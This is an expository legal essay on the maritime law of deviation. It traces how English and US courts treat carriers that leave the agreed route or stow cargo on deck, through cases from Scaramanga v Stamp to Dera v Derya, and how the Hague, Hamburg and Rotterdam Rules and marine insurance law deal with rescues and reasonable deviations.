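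The House of Lords returned to the subject in *Photo Production Ltd Respondents and Securicor Transport Ltd Appellants* (1980). Securicor had agreed to send a night patrol round a factory, and its employee deliberately started a fire that destroyed it. The contract contained a clause excusing Securicor for acts of its employees that it could not have foreseen. legalguide.ie's *Other Discharge* reproduces Lord Wilberforce's description of how Lord Denning had dealt with the clause in the Court of Appeal. Denning first asked whether the breach was fundamental, and once he had decided that it was, the court itself took the clause away, whatever its wording.

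The Lords reversed that decision and overruled *Harbutt's*. Lord Wilberforce gave practical reasons, which Carr (2018), in *Dera Commercial Estate v Derya Inc*, sets out at length. Parliament had by then passed the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which lets courts test many exemption clauses for reasonableness. He saw no need for judges to rearrange agreements between businesses of similar bargaining strength that insure their risks. He also thought the doctrine too uncertain, because it was unclear how badly the fire had to damage the factory before the breach became fundamental, and whether the contract ended on the night of the fire or on the day the owner decided to end it.

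### Lord Wilberforce's two suggestions

Counsel in *Photo Production* had relied on *Hain*, so Lord Wilberforce had to address it. He offered two views of the deviation cases. In *Suisse Atlantique* he had suggested that they follow the normal principles of contract law, so that the parties' intentions decide which clauses still apply after a deviation. Now he added that it might be better to treat them as a class of their own, with "special rules derived from historical and commercial reasons". He did not choose between the two views or say what those reasons were. His only firm point was that the deviation cases could not lay down rules for contracts in general.

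If deviation has special rules, the carrier of the 20 crates that stevedores dropped after a one-day detour owes the full $200,000. If normal principles apply, a court has to interpret the clause that excuses stevedores' negligence. It may well conclude that the parties meant the clause to cover dropped crates regardless of any earlier detour, in which case the carrier owes nothing.

Hubbard, writing in New Zealand six years after *Photo Production*, tried to explain deviation using normal contract principles. He relied on an analysis by Lord Diplock, who sat in that case. Lord Diplock called the things each party promises to do its primary obligations. A party that breaks one has a secondary obligation to pay compensation, and the rest of the contract usually continues. The innocent party can end the contract if the breach deprives it of substantially the whole benefit, or if the parties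 have agreed, expressly or by implication, that any breach of a particular term is enough, however slight. Lord Diplock gave the duty not to deviate as an example of such a term.

On that view, the rule in *Hain* that looks most extreme, the right to end the contract for a trivial deviation, is quite orthodox. Carr lists it as one of two conflicts with modern law, because a breach must now deprive the innocent party of the entire benefit, but that is only one of Lord Diplock's two routes to ending a contract. Her other conflict is harder to explain away. Today, ending a contract excuses the party who ends it, and sometimes both sides, from further performance, but the contract still governs what has already happened. Under *Hain*, ending the contract cancels all of it back to the moment the ship left her route.

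For Hubbard, the effect of deviation depends on the clause. He treats the exceptions as part of the definition of what the carrier promised and reads into them a condition that the ship be on the agreed voyage, so a deviating carrier loses them. The carrier keeps the time limit, because the House of Lords held in *Heyman v Darwins* (1942) that an arbitration clause survives the end of the contract, and the Privy Council later applied the same reasoning to a time limit.

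Hubbard had the most trouble with the package limit. Under the Hague Rules the carrier's liability shall not "in any event" exceed the limit, and in 1981 the House of Lords had enforced similar words against the owner of a fishing boat. The boat, worth over £55,000, sank through a security company's negligence, and the company paid £1,000. In the older deviation cases, the courts nevertheless denied carriers the limit. Hubbard could reconcile those cases with the modern law only by implying a term that the limit does not apply after a deviation, or by stretching the meaning of "in any event", and he found neither satisfactory.

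### Four cases that were not about the route

For the next thirty years, English judges discussed deviation mostly in cases where the ship had kept to its route. The usual complaint was that the carrier had put cargo on deck after promising to carry it in the hold. Deck cargo is more exposed to the sea, and ordinary cargo insurance may not cover it. Some courts therefore called unauthorised deck carriage a quasi-deviation, meaning a breach so serious that it should have the same effect as a change of route.

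In *The Antares* (1987) the Court of Appeal held that a carrier that had stowed goods on deck without permission could still use the one-year time limit in the Hague-Visby Rules. The cargo side relied on a passage in *Scrutton on Charterparties*, a standard textbook, which said that such stowage sets aside the exceptions in the bill of lading. Lord Justice Lloyd said that *Suisse Atlantique* had sounded the death knell of the doctrine behind that passage and that "the corpse was buried" in *Photo Production*, so the passage was no longer law.

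That holding concerned deck cargo. Lloyd added in brackets that he would favour absorbing the true deviation cases into ordinary contract law too, but he did not need to decide the point. He repeated the remark in *The Sara D*, according to Baughen in *Does Deviation Still Matter?*, but again he did not decide the point, so the law did not change.

In *The Chanda* (1989), by contrast, the carrier could not rely on the package limit after putting part of an asphalt drying and mixing plant on deck in breach of contract. The judge treated this as a question of interpretation, as *Photo Production* required. In his view, some clauses, including the package limit, clearly protect the shipowner only if it keeps its promise to stow the goods below deck. So the modern method does not always favour the carrier.

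*The Kapitan Petko Voivoda* tested that reading. Steamship Mutual's *Unauthorised Deck Carriage* (2003) gives the facts. The ship loaded 34 new excavators at Inchon in Korea for Istanbul and stowed them all below deck. Somebody had miscalculated how much cargo she would load on the way, so at Xingang in China the crew or stevedores moved 26 of the excavators onto the deck without telling the shippers. Eight of them broke loose in heavy weather and went overboard. Each was worth almost $100,000, and the claim came to about $785,000.

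The contract applied the Hague Rules as enacted in Turkey, which had never updated the liability limit of around 15 US cents a package. If each lost excavator was one package, the carrier owed $1.20 for all eight. If each bag of spare parts counted separately, it owed $2.40. The carrier would owe more only if carrying the cargo on deck removed the limit.

Mr Justice Langley held in *Daewoo Heavy Industries Ltd and Another v Klipriver Shipping Ltd and Another* (2002) that it did not, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2003. Lord Justice Longmore thought that "in any event" most naturally meant "in every case", however serious the breach. He relied on *The Happy Ranger* (2002), in which the court had applied the same words after the carrier breached its duty to provide a seaworthy ship. Seaworthiness is the more basic duty, so the case about the excavators was easier. *The Chanda* was wrong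 because nobody in that case had dealt with those words.

Lord Justice Judge said that the 15-cent limit, absurd as it looks, was "precisely what the shipper agreed". The shipper could have avoided it by declaring the value of the goods. UK P&I Club's *Kapitan Petko Voivoda* lists other options the court mentioned, such as agreeing a higher maximum or writing the Hague-Visby Rules into the contract. Those rules remove the limit if the carrier meant to cause the damage, or was reckless and knew that damage would probably result. This test depends on the carrier's state of mind and the harm it foresaw, not on the type of breach.

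According to the CML CMI Database, the carrier of the excavators would probably have failed if it had relied on the exceptions in the Hague Rules, because of causation. Bad packing, for example, is a listed exception. But even if the shipper had packed the excavators badly, that would hardly have mattered in the hold, and they went overboard because they were on deck. The ordinary rules of breach can therefore deny a carrier its exceptions without any special rule, provided that the breach helped to cause the loss.

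Longmore said that nobody had yet conclusively decided whether the old cases on true deviation, meaning a change of route, were as obsolete as the doctrine of fundamental breach, and he declined to decide it himself. But he observed that the Hague Rules are an international convention, which courts should read by widely accepted principles, while the English deviation rule is a peculiar creation of the common law. The parties then settled, so the House of Lords never heard the case.

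### The Sur and the route to Turkey

The question finally arose over a change of route in *Dera Commercial Estate v Derya Inc*, also known as the *Sur*, after the ship. In 2011 the ship carried 18,000 tonnes of Indian maize, which Dera had bought for about $6 million, to Aqaba in Jordan. Customs officers found broken kernels and apparent fungus and refused to let the maize in. The ship lay at Aqaba for weeks with the cargo on board while Dera tried to change their minds. On 8 November it sailed for Turkey without Dera's consent. A Turkish court ordered a sale of the maize, and the shipowner kept the proceeds towards its claim for the delay.

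Dera had appointed an arbitrator in London in October 2011, well within the one-year limit in the Hague Rules, but then did nothing with its claim until June 2015. The arbitrators struck the claim out for inordinate delay. They compared the delay of three years and eight months with the one-year limit, which made it look very long. Dera answered that the voyage to Turkey was a deviation, so the ordinary six-year period for contract claims applied instead of the one-year limit. The same delay would look less extreme when compared with six years.

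Mrs Justice Carr agreed with the shipowner about what the law ought to be. She saw no sound basis for treating a change of route differently from deck carriage, since both are very serious breaches that differ at most in degree. On her reading, "in any event" covered deviation as well. She said she would have let the carrier keep the time limit if she had been free to.

She held the opposite. *Hain* was a House of Lords decision on this point, and Lord Wilberforce had named it in *Photo Production* and deliberately left it alone, so a High Court judge could not treat it as overruled. She concluded that a deviating carrier cannot rely on the one-year limit if the other party elects to end the contract. Dera had not argued at the hearing that *Hain* was binding, and did so only after the judge asked both sides to address the question in writing.

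The decision is narrower than some accounts of it. Dera first raised deviation in argument before the arbitrators, who made no finding on whether the trip to Turkey was a deviation or whether Dera had elected to end the contract. According to the official summary, Judiciary of England and Wales' *Dera Commercial Estate -v- Derya Inc* (2018), the arbitrators erred by striking out the claim before deciding the question of election. Clyde & Co's *Geographical Deviation And The Hague/Hague-Visby Rules* (2018) reports that the case went back to them for those findings. The law firm also reported that October that the judgment was under appeal.

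Judges had therefore criticised the strict rule in cases where it did not affect the result, and the first modern judge whose decision depended on it applied it while saying that it was wrong. The textbooks she quoted disagree about how long the rule can last. *Scrutton* expects the ordinary-breach view to prevail. *Carver* urges the courts to adopt that view, but concedes that the argument from "in any event" is weaker under the Hague Rules, because a deviation that removes the contract arguably removes those words too. Under Hague-Visby the words have the force of law and do not depend on the contract. *Lewison on the Interpretation of Contracts* sees no way to avoid the special rules unless the Supreme Court overrules a decision such as *Hain*.

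### Quasi-deviation in the United States

American courts had extended the rule to other breaches long before *Karsales*. The leading judgment is by Rogers (1921), in *The Sarnia*. A shipper sent motor cars from New York to Lisbon under a bill of lading that called for carriage below deck. The ship followed her proper route, but the carrier put the cars on deck, and they arrived damaged. The bill also valued each car at $100, and the parties had based the freight on that value.

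The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, treated the deck carriage as a deviation and struck out the valuation clause. Rogers noted that courts had already applied the word broadly. In an earlier case, *The Indrapura*, a judge had applied it to a shipowner that put its ship into dry dock with the cargo still on board, because the shipper had never agreed to have its goods lifted out of the water. In *The Sarnia*, Rogers relied mainly on risk. A shipper accepts a low value for its cars on the understanding that they will travel in the hold. If the carrier exposes them to the open sea, and also voids the shipper's insurance, it has destroyed the basis on which the shipper accepted that value.

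Judge Mack dissented. He thought a valuation differs from an exemption because it leaves the carrier liable and only sets how much it pays. In his view, the shipper had paid a lower rate in return for the low valuation and should not be able to claim the higher value once something went wrong. He made an exception for a carrier that takes the goods and keeps them, since it would otherwise profit by paying $100 for a car. His distinction resembles the approach of later English courts, which also consider what a limit was meant to do before deciding whether a breach removes it.

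The majority view still held in 2003, when Steamship Mutual warned its members that American courts would refuse the statutory package limit to a carrier that put cargo on deck under a bill of lading promising carriage below. The owner of the excavators would have recovered a good deal more in New York than in London.

The rule already covered only voluntary departures, however, and the Second Circuit refused to extend it to aircraft. In *Lichten v. E. Airlines, Inc* (1951; reproduced on the legal research site Go Syfert), an airline carried a passenger's suitcase past Philadelphia to Newark and handed it to a stranger. When the bag came back, jewellery worth $3,187.95 was missing. The airline had filed a tariff with its regulator that excluded liability for jewellery. Relying on *The Sarnia*, the passenger argued that the airline had lost that protection by carrying the bag too far.

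Judge Chase, for the majority, held that the tariff had to apply to "all matters arising from the attempted performance of the contract". Congress wanted uniform terms for every passenger, and a court could not suspend them whenever an airline performed badly. A New York federal court took the same view in a 1993 case against United Parcel Service, noting that the claimants could not cite any decision applying the maritime doctrine to carriers with filed tariffs. But a 1984 District of Columbia judgment refers to cases in which a material deviation did defeat an airline's tariff limits.

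These decisions confine the doctrine to carriage by sea and do not weaken it there, but their reasoning raises a problem for it. The package limit in the US Carriage of Goods by Sea Act is also a uniform term that Congress approved, so it is not obvious why a sea carrier should lose that limit for stowing a crate on deck when an airline keeps the limit in its tariff after giving a suitcase to a stranger.

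### The case for abolition, and a reply

Most academic writers oppose the strict rule. Dockray concludes that the modern law is unjustified and "hopelessly at odds" with the rest of contract law. The history he traces supports the argument, because a rule that developed piecemeal has less claim to respect than a settled principle.

Baughen argues against the idea that deviation differs in kind from other breaches. The traditional explanation is that a carrier that deviates has done something other than what it contracted to do, rather than performing the contract badly. He suspects that most laymen would call this semantics, since the injured party sees only degrees of bad performance. He also separates three situations: the detour does no damage, it is one of several causes of the damage, or the goods are lost during it. The case of the excavators shows that ordinary rules of causation can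 deal with a breach that is one cause among several, and they will usually deal with a loss during the detour too. For the exceptions, then, the strict rule matters mainly when the detour was harmless.

Mills, in *The Future of Deviation in the Law of the Carriage of Goods*, describes how judges once applied the rule on land, to a carrier that sent goods by ordinary coach after agreeing to use the mail coach, and to a railway that sent a consignment of theatrical props to the wrong place. These examples count against Lord Wilberforce's second suggestion, because a rule that once applied to coaches and railways can hardly depend on anything peculiar to the sea. But they also show that the rule is much older than the doctrine of fundamental breach, and need not be abandoned along with it.

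A defender of *Hain* can argue that Lord Wilberforce's complaints about fundamental breach don't apply to deviation. He complained that nobody could tell when a breach became fundamental, or on what date the contract ended. With deviation, any unjustified departure is enough, "however slight", and if the cargo owner ends the contract, it ends from the moment the ship left its route. This certainty is part of what makes the rule harsh. Parties can still dispute whether a departure was justified and whether the cargo owner waived it, as the five rulings on the *Tregenna* showed, but under any rule courts would have to decide whether the departure was justified.

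The other half of his reasoning also fits shipping badly. He was content to give up judicial control of exemption clauses because Parliament had supplied a statutory test of reasonableness, but that test hardly applies to the carriage of goods by sea. Carr accepted this but thought that insured businesses of equal strength could protect themselves. That may be true of a charterer who negotiates with a shipowner, but a trader who buys the cargo while it is at sea has to take the bill of lading as it stands.

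If deviation is an ordinary breach, a carrier whose detour causes no damage or significant delay owes almost nothing. A carrier that earns $50,000 from an unauthorised call could then keep the money and treat the promised route as optional. The strict rule can make the carrier pay for deviating, but the amount depends on later accidents that may have nothing to do with the detour, and the carrier pays nothing if there are none.

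The critics have much the better case on the time limit. A deadline for suing has no connection with the route, other procedural clauses survive the end of a contract, and the words "in any event" are very plain. The package limit uses the same words. The critics' case is weaker on the exceptions, since even Hubbard, working with ordinary principles, reads them as applying only on the agreed voyage. If the Supreme Court overruled *Hain*, carriers would probably regain both limits but still have to argue about the exceptions.

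Until then, the table below shows the position for a voluntary and unjustified change of route. It assumes that the cargo owner has ended the contract, because a cargo owner who knowingly keeps the contract alive leaves all the carrier's protections in place.

| Protection | England, since *Dera v Derya* | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | Lost, apart from a common carrier's few defences | Lost, because the carrier becomes an insurer of the cargo (*The Willdomino*) |
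| Package limit | Lost according to Clyde & Co, though Carr ruled only on the time limit | Probably lost, by analogy with the deck-carriage cases |
| Time limit | Lost, so the cargo owner has six years to sue instead of one | Uncertain: the reasoning in *The Sarnia* points to loss, but the case did not involve a time limit and predates the 1936 Act |
| Freight | Not due under the contract; *Hain* left open a claim for a reasonable sum | Probably the same, if American law follows *Hain* as Hand thought |
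| General average contribution | Not due under the contract, but a separate average bond can make the cargo owner liable | Probably not due under the contract, on the same assumption |

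## Departures to save life or property

None of this applies if the law permits the departure, and the law most firmly permits departures to save life. The English Court of Appeal set the limits of that permission in 1880, in a case about a ship that stopped to help another and was itself lost.

### Scaramanga v Stamp

Scaramanga & Co had chartered the ship to carry wheat from Cronstadt, near St Petersburg, to the Mediterranean. The charterparty excused the shipowners for losses caused by perils of the sea. *A critical analysis of the implied obligation against unjustified deviation* (Alawneh, 2015) recounts that the ship's master came across the *Arion*, a vessel in distress, and agreed to tow it for a fee into the Texel, on the Dutch coast. The Texel was off his direct course. During the tow the ship ran aground and became a total loss, along with the wheat.

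*Important To Ship-owners*, a report in the *Ann Arbor Argus* of 11 June 1880, adds that the fee was £1,000, that the weather was fair, and that the crew of the disabled steamer could have saved themselves without much difficulty by abandoning her. The newspaper describes the claimants as the insurers of the wheat, whereas Alawneh describes them as the charterers. Both may be right, because an insurer that has paid for a loss normally sues in the name of the party it paid.

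Stranding is a peril of the sea, so the owners would have owed nothing for the wheat if the ship had stranded on the agreed route. But the court held that the tow was an unjustified deviation, and the owners had to pay the wheat's full value. They would probably have lost under Tindal's older test too, since they could hardly prove that a ship that grounded on the way to the Texel would have grounded anyway.

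Chief Justice Cockburn had no English decision to follow, so he turned to American ones. The court in *Bond v. The Cora* had said that a ship could leave her course to save a man's life without deviating. In *Crocker et al. v. Jackson*, Judge Sprague had said the same of delay to save life, but not of delay merely to save property. Cockburn drew the English rule from cases like these. A ship may leave her route to save life, or to communicate with a ship in distress, since that may be necessary to save life. If she leaves it only to save property, the usual consequences of deviation follow.

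Many rescues aim to save both life and property. Cockburn protected these if saving the property was the only way to save the people and a genuine wish to save them was "part of the motive". A master who was also thinking of his fee would therefore keep the protection.

Under this rule, the master was entitled to approach the *Arion* to find out what was wrong, and he could also have taken her crew aboard. His owners became liable because he towed the steamer when her crew did not need him to.

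### Why property was different

Cockburn thought the impulse to help people in danger at sea too valuable for the law to discourage. If a rescue could make the shipowner lose every exception in the contract, a master would have to consider his employer's liability before going to help. A rule that permits rescue puts the risk on the cargo owner, but anyone who sends goods by sea might be expected to accept that risk.

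Maritime law already encouraged people to save property by granting salvage, a reward for rescuing a ship or cargo from danger. The court in *Bond v. The Cora* thought that the reward should pay for the labour and the risk, and be generous enough to encourage others to do the same. It described one-third of the value saved as the usual rate, except where the salvor's merit was extraordinary or the property was very large or very small. The *Argus* report defended the English decision by arguing that nobody has a moral duty to save a stranger's goods, so a captain who leaves his course to earn salvage should take the risk himself.

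Suppose a shipowner whose vessel is carrying wheat worth £20,000 can earn £1,000 by towing a disabled ship. If the tow carries a 2 per cent chance of losing the wheat, the expected loss is £400. A shipowner who must pay for lost wheat will accept the job, because the fee exceeds the expected loss by £600 (leaving aside the danger to his own ship). If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected loss is £2,000 and he will refuse. But if the cargo owner bears the loss, the shipowner has a reason to accept both jobs, even though the second is bad for everybody except him and perhaps the owner of the disabled ship.

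The 1880 rule therefore does not prevent property salvage, but it makes the shipowner consider the cost to the cargo he is already carrying, which he can try to recover through the fee or insure against. ICLR's catchwords for *The Edenmore*, an 1893 Admiralty case, record a dispute over how an extra insurance premium paid for a deviation should affect the size and division of a salvage award.

Someone who saves only people can't claim a salvage fee. The *Text of Convention* scheduled to the UK's Merchant Shipping Act 1995 defines a salvage operation to cover acts to assist "a vessel or any other property in danger". If a master takes a crew off a sinking ship and leaves the ship to sink, there is no rescued property to pay him from. If the owner of the master's ship also had to pay for any cargo damaged during the rescue, the owner could only lose money by it.

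According to Alawneh, the Court of Appeal held in *The Farnley Hall* (1881) that deviating to save property alone is unjustified, however small the detour. Lord Justice Brett reasoned that the salvage delays and endangers the cargo on the rescuing ship. The owner of that cargo normally gets nothing from the rescue.

A master may, however, leave the route to save the carrier's own ship or the cargo aboard her, and sometimes he must. Alawneh cites *Notara v Henderson* (1870), where part of the cargo had become wet and the court held that the captain had to consider the cargo owners' interests as well as the shipowner's. In *Kish v Taylor* (1912), the court held that a ship could deviate to a port of refuge even though overloading had put her in danger. The cargo owner could still claim for the overloading.

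### Crew in danger, no crew, and a crew that could leave

Suppose the ship carrying the 20 crates meets a disabled freighter in a gale. The freighter's crew cannot launch a boat, and the ship can save them only by towing the freighter into shelter. Under Cockburn's rule, the tow is lawful even if the master agrees a large fee first. If heavy seas then ruin the crates, the carrier can still rely on its exception for perils of the sea.

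Now suppose that the freighter's crew left days ago and it is drifting with nobody aboard, so no life depends on the tow. The master may approach to check for people, but once he knows there are none, he tows the freighter at his owner's risk. If the crates are ruined, the carrier owes the full $200,000.

In the third case, the crew are still aboard, the sea is calm, and they could cross to the rescuing ship by boat, as in *Scaramanga*. The carrier is protected while the master stops and takes them off, but not if he tows the freighter instead.

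Alawneh argues that the distinction was unworkable because the crew, ship and cargo are often inseparable and a master will usually mean to save all three. This is less of a problem than he suggests, since Cockburn allowed mixed motives and asked only whether the people could be saved without the ship. That can still be very hard to judge at sea, where the master does not know, as a court will months later, whether a calm afternoon will turn into a gale before a slow tow reaches port. A crew may also refuse to leave a ship they think they can save.

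*Crocker* offers a partial solution. The case concerned the towing of a brig whose crew, it was argued, could have been taken off instead. Sprague was prepared to give a master with mixed motives the benefit of the doubt. That seems right for a decision made in a hurry, but it would not have helped the owners in *Scaramanga*, where the fair weather left little doubt.

### Property under the Hague, Hamburg and Rotterdam Rules

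The Hague Rules of 1924 abandoned Cockburn's distinction. Article IV rule 4 protects any deviation "in saving or attempting to save life or property at sea", and the Hague-Visby version keeps those words (reproduced in Baragwanath, Chambers and Fogarty, 2009, *Tasman Orient Line CV v New Zealand China Clays Limited and Ors*). Such a deviation is not a breach of the rules or of the contract, and the carrier is not liable for any resulting loss. The same rule also protects "any reasonable deviation", which is a separate and more difficult permission. The 1924 text, which the House of Lords quoted in *Stag Line Ltd v Foscolo, Mango & Company Ltd*, already covered property, although Alawneh credits the Hague-Visby Rules with adding it.

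The owners of the wheat in *Scaramanga* would probably have lost their case under the Hague Rules. The master was trying to save a ship at sea, and rule 4 allows this even if the crew of that ship could have left. *Scaramanga* still matters for charterparties, because the Hague Rules apply to a charterparty only if the parties write them in.

The word "reasonable" in rule 4 does not obviously apply to rescues. A ship full of fruit might spend four days towing an empty barge worth less than the fruit. If the fruit rots, then on the plain words of the rule its owner bears the loss and the shipowner keeps the salvage. The 1880 rule prevented this result. One defence of the result is that all traders gain if ships help one another, since a trader with cargo on the rescuing ship today may have cargo on the disabled one next year. But that argument supports only sensible rescues, because traders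 gain nothing when a ship saves a barge and loses a more valuable cargo.

Under article 5(6) of the Hamburg Rules of 1978 (United Nations, 1994), the carrier is not liable for loss, damage or delay that results from measures to save life or from "reasonable measures to save property at sea". Only measures to save property have to be reasonable. A court would presumably compare the value of what the master hoped to save with the danger and delay to his own cargo, so letting fruit rot for four days to save a cheap barge would fail the test. The article makes an exception for general average, so if the master throws some of the cargo overboard to save the ship and the rest, the shipowner must still contribute a share of the loss.

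A carrier that takes unreasonable measures to save property also loses less under the Hamburg Rules than it would under the strict rule. It is liable for the resulting damage unless it proves that it took all measures that could reasonably be required. Even then, it keeps its limit of liability unless it acted with the kind of intent or recklessness that also removes the limit under Hague-Visby. An unreasonable tow that ruined the 20 crates would normally cost the carrier at most $36,000 instead of $200,000.

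The Rotterdam Rules also distinguish between saving life and saving property. Saving or attempting to save life at sea can relieve the carrier of liability, but for property only reasonable measures can. Under article 24 of the text adopted by the United Nations (2008), even a deviation that is a breach does not by itself deprive the carrier of its defences or limits on liability, apart from a narrow exception. The convention is not in force, but if it were, a wrong decision about a rescue would cost the carrier much less than it did in 1880.

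### The cargo owner's insurance

British insurance law stayed closer to Cockburn's view. *Marine Insurance Act 1906, Section 49* lists the deviations that leave a policy intact, including those made to save someone's life or to help a distressed ship "where human life may be in danger", and those reasonably necessary to get medical or surgical help for someone on board. When the reason for the detour ends, the ship must resume her course with reasonable dispatch, so a master who has landed survivors cannot go on to an unrelated port under the same excuse.

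The word "may" helps a master who turns out to have been mistaken about the danger. The section also does not require that the crew were unable to leave without a tow, so it might excuse a tow that Cockburn would not have protected, if life was in some danger. But it does not excuse a deviation to save an abandoned ship unless a special term in the policy allows one.

This leaves a gap in protection for cargo carried under the Hague or Hague-Visby Rules. If the ship carrying the 20 crates tows an abandoned barge and the crates are ruined, the carrier can rely on article IV rule 4, and the insurer can rely on *Marine Insurance Act 1906, Section 46*, which discharges it from the time of an unexcused deviation. The cargo owner then has no claim against either, although it had no say in the tow and no share in the reward.

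The next table compares the three rescues under each set of rules.

| Rescue | Common law since 1880 | Hague and Hague-Visby | Hamburg and Rotterdam | Section 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew in danger, and a tow is the only way to save them | Permitted | Permitted | Protected, as saving life | Excused |
| Abandoned ship | Not permitted | Permitted | Protected only if reasonable | Not excused without a special term |
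| Crew could leave safely, but the master tows the ship | Taking them off is permitted, the tow is not | Permitted | Tow protected only if reasonable | Arguable, and depends on whether life may be in danger |

### The duty to rescue, and who pays

These rules concern what a carrier may do without breaking its contract or losing insurance cover, but a master also has a duty to rescue people, whatever the contract provides. Under article 10 of the 1989 *International Convention on Salvage*, every master must assist any person in danger of being lost at sea, so far as he can without serious danger to his ship and the people on board. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, the main treaty on ship safety, similarly requires masters to go to people in distress.

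The duty under article 10 is narrower than the permission in the Hague Rules because it covers only people. A master may therefore sail past an empty freighter, even though the Rules would allow him to deviate to tow it. If the freighter's crew are aboard and can leave safely, he must help them but need not save the ship.

Article 10 also puts the duty on the master personally and provides that the owner is not liable if the master breaches it. An owner who cared only about money might therefore prefer the ship to keep going, and the master would have to choose between his employer's schedule and his own legal duty. Protection from the deviation rule gives the owner one less reason to pressure him. It would also make little sense to require a master to leave his route and then deprive the carrier of its contract because he obeyed.

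A rescue still costs money when the law permits it. For a hypothetical ship that costs $25,000 a day to run, including fuel, a three-day detour to pick up survivors and land them costs the owner $75,000. The owner pays first but may be able to recover some of the cost from its liability insurer. The Swedish Club, one such insurer, treats a search for a crew member or anyone else lost overboard as justified in its commentary *section 8 deviation*, and notes that its rules may cover the cost. The carrier is not liable for damage or delay to the goods that results from the rescue, so the cargo owner bears that loss and must look to its own insurance.

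## Reasonable deviation, liberty clauses and dangerous waters

A carrier can also lawfully leave its route for reasons other than rescue. The Hague Rules excuse "any reasonable deviation", so a carrier can deviate first and justify its choice later. The contract may also contain a liberty clause, which permits the ship to call at other ports or change its route. Since late 2023, shipowners have needed one or the other to justify sailing round Africa on voyages that would normally use the Suez Canal. Older cases with less dramatic facts determine how much protection they have.

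### The call at St Ives

In the summer of 1929 the steamship *Ixia* left Swansea with coal for Constantinople. Her owners had fitted an apparatus that used waste heat to save fuel. It was not working properly, so they put two engineers aboard to test it. The engineers were to go ashore with the pilot near Lundy, but the firemen had been drinking heavily before they joined the ship and could not raise enough steam for the test before the pilot left. The ship carried the engineers on down the coast and then turned about five miles off her course to land them at St Ives.

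After calling at St Ives, the ship kept close to the Cornish coast instead of heading straight back to the usual route. She struck a rock in mid-afternoon, when visibility was up to six miles. Nobody died, but the shipowners lost the ship and the cargo owners lost the coal. The shipowners' exceptions from liability would have covered a wreck on the agreed route, so the dispute in *Stag Line Ltd v Foscolo, Mango & Company Ltd* (1931) was about whether the call at St Ives was permitted.

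The owners first relied on a clause that let the ship call at any ports "for bunkering or other purposes". Lord Buckmaster thought that the word "bunkering" must limit the "other purposes", since otherwise there was no point in mentioning it. He saw no similarity between taking on fuel and putting two men ashore. He also refused to let the Hague exceptions cover an unreasonable deviation, because that would have left the rule on reasonable deviation with almost no effect.

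Lord Buckmaster found it harder to decide whether the call was reasonable. He said that a court must consider every circumstance, and that the deviation must be reasonable "in relation to both parties to the contract and not merely to one". Lord Atkin, in the same case, asked what a prudent person in control of the voyage would have done, bearing in mind the contract and everyone's interests but treating nobody's as decisive. The two tests are compatible if Lord Buckmaster meant that the master must consider the cargo owner's interests, not that the deviation must benefit the cargo owner. Few people would object to a short detour to put a sick sailor ashore, although it doesn't benefit the owner of the coal.

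The House of Lords upheld the decision against the owners, and the facts support it. The test of the apparatus served only the owners, who wanted a smaller fuel bill, and the engineers were still aboard only because the owners' own firemen were drunk. The cargo owners gained nothing and had their coal taken close to a dangerous coast. In the owners' favour, the detour was short, and two engineers could hardly be expected to go to Constantinople. A more forgiving court might have excused the call, but the course after St Ives is difficult to excuse because the engineers were ashore by then and the ship had no reason to stay near the rocks.

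### A ship wanted for the Falklands

In *Sedco v Strathewe*, an American case in the CMI Database, the problem began when the British government requisitioned the *Strathewe* for the Falklands War. She had recently left Dubai for Houston with 18 packages of oil drilling equipment. The government asked her owners, P&O, to unload at a convenient port and send her to Southampton with minimal delay. Malta was on the way, and another P&O ship would later be going there en route to the United States. P&O unloaded the equipment at Malta for the second ship to collect, but did not tell Sedco, which had sold the equipment to a buyer in Texas.

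Sixteen packages reached Houston. The other two stayed on a pier in Malta and had only salvage value by the time they were found.

The US Carriage of Goods by Sea Act adds a proviso to the Hague rule on deviation, which created a difficulty for P&O that English shipowners do not face. If a ship deviates "for the purpose of loading or unloading cargo or passengers", the deviation is prima facie unreasonable, so the carrier has to show that it was reasonable. The proviso targets the most profitable detours, because a carrier that goes out of its way to pick up another customer's goods earns extra freight while the cargo already aboard arrives late.

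The trial court found the detour unreasonable and awarded Sedco $182,637.48. The Second Circuit agreed that the presumption of unreasonableness applied, since the ship had gone to Malta to unload, but it held that the requisition made the detour reasonable. P&O therefore kept its $500-per-package limit and owed $1,000 for the two packages. The court was also unsure whether the detour was fully voluntary, because the government had ordered P&O to unload but let it choose the port.

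P&O still had to pay the $1,000, because a carrier with a good reason to leave its route must still look after the goods. After the unloading, its agents failed to reload the two packages but recorded all 18 as aboard the second ship, and P&O then told Sedco that the missing ones were still on the *Strathewe*. P&O pleaded the exception for "restraint of princes", which covers interference by a government, but the court found that P&O's negligence had caused the loss, not the requisition.

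P&O chose Malta partly for its own convenience, as the owners of the *Ixia* chose St Ives. But P&O could no longer complete the voyage with the ship it had promised, and it picked a port from which the equipment could continue to Houston. It is more surprising that P&O's silence about the transfer did not count against it, since Sedco could not check its own insurance or send someone to watch a transfer it did not know about.

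### Clauses that seemed to permit anything

A shipowner that does not want to argue about whether a deviation was reasonable can write permission to deviate into its contract. In *Leduc v Ward* (1888), the contract for carrying rape seed from Fiume, on the Adriatic, to Dunkirk gave the ship "liberty to call at any ports in any order". The ship headed for Glasgow and sank in a storm off the mouth of the Clyde. Read literally, the clause allowed it to call at any port in the world, including Glasgow.

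Lord Esher read the clause as a commercial term with a narrower meaning, in a passage that *Ardan S. S. Co., Limited, v. Theband et al* quotes at length. He held that it covered only ports substantially on the course of the named voyage. The ship could leave her track to enter one of these ports, since she could not call there otherwise, and the words "in any order" let her visit them out of geographical sequence. The clause did not cover Glasgow, which was not on the way from Fiume to Dunkirk.

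A federal court in New York decided *Ardan* itself in the same year. The *Ardanach* was carrying hemp from Progreso, in Mexico, to New York under a bill of lading that allowed her "to tow and assist vessels in all situations". She sailed 40 miles directly away from New York to collect a disabled vessel and towed it to Key West, so the passage took 14 days instead of seven or eight. Judge Brown held that the clause covered only ships in trouble that the *Ardanach* met in the ordinary course of her voyage. Otherwise, he said, cargoes would be subject to "the speculative ventures of masters". He also doubted whether the clause bound the charterer, because it was in the bill of lading and not the charterparty. The hemp arrived safely, so the charterer claimed only $472.22, for extra insurance and lost interest.

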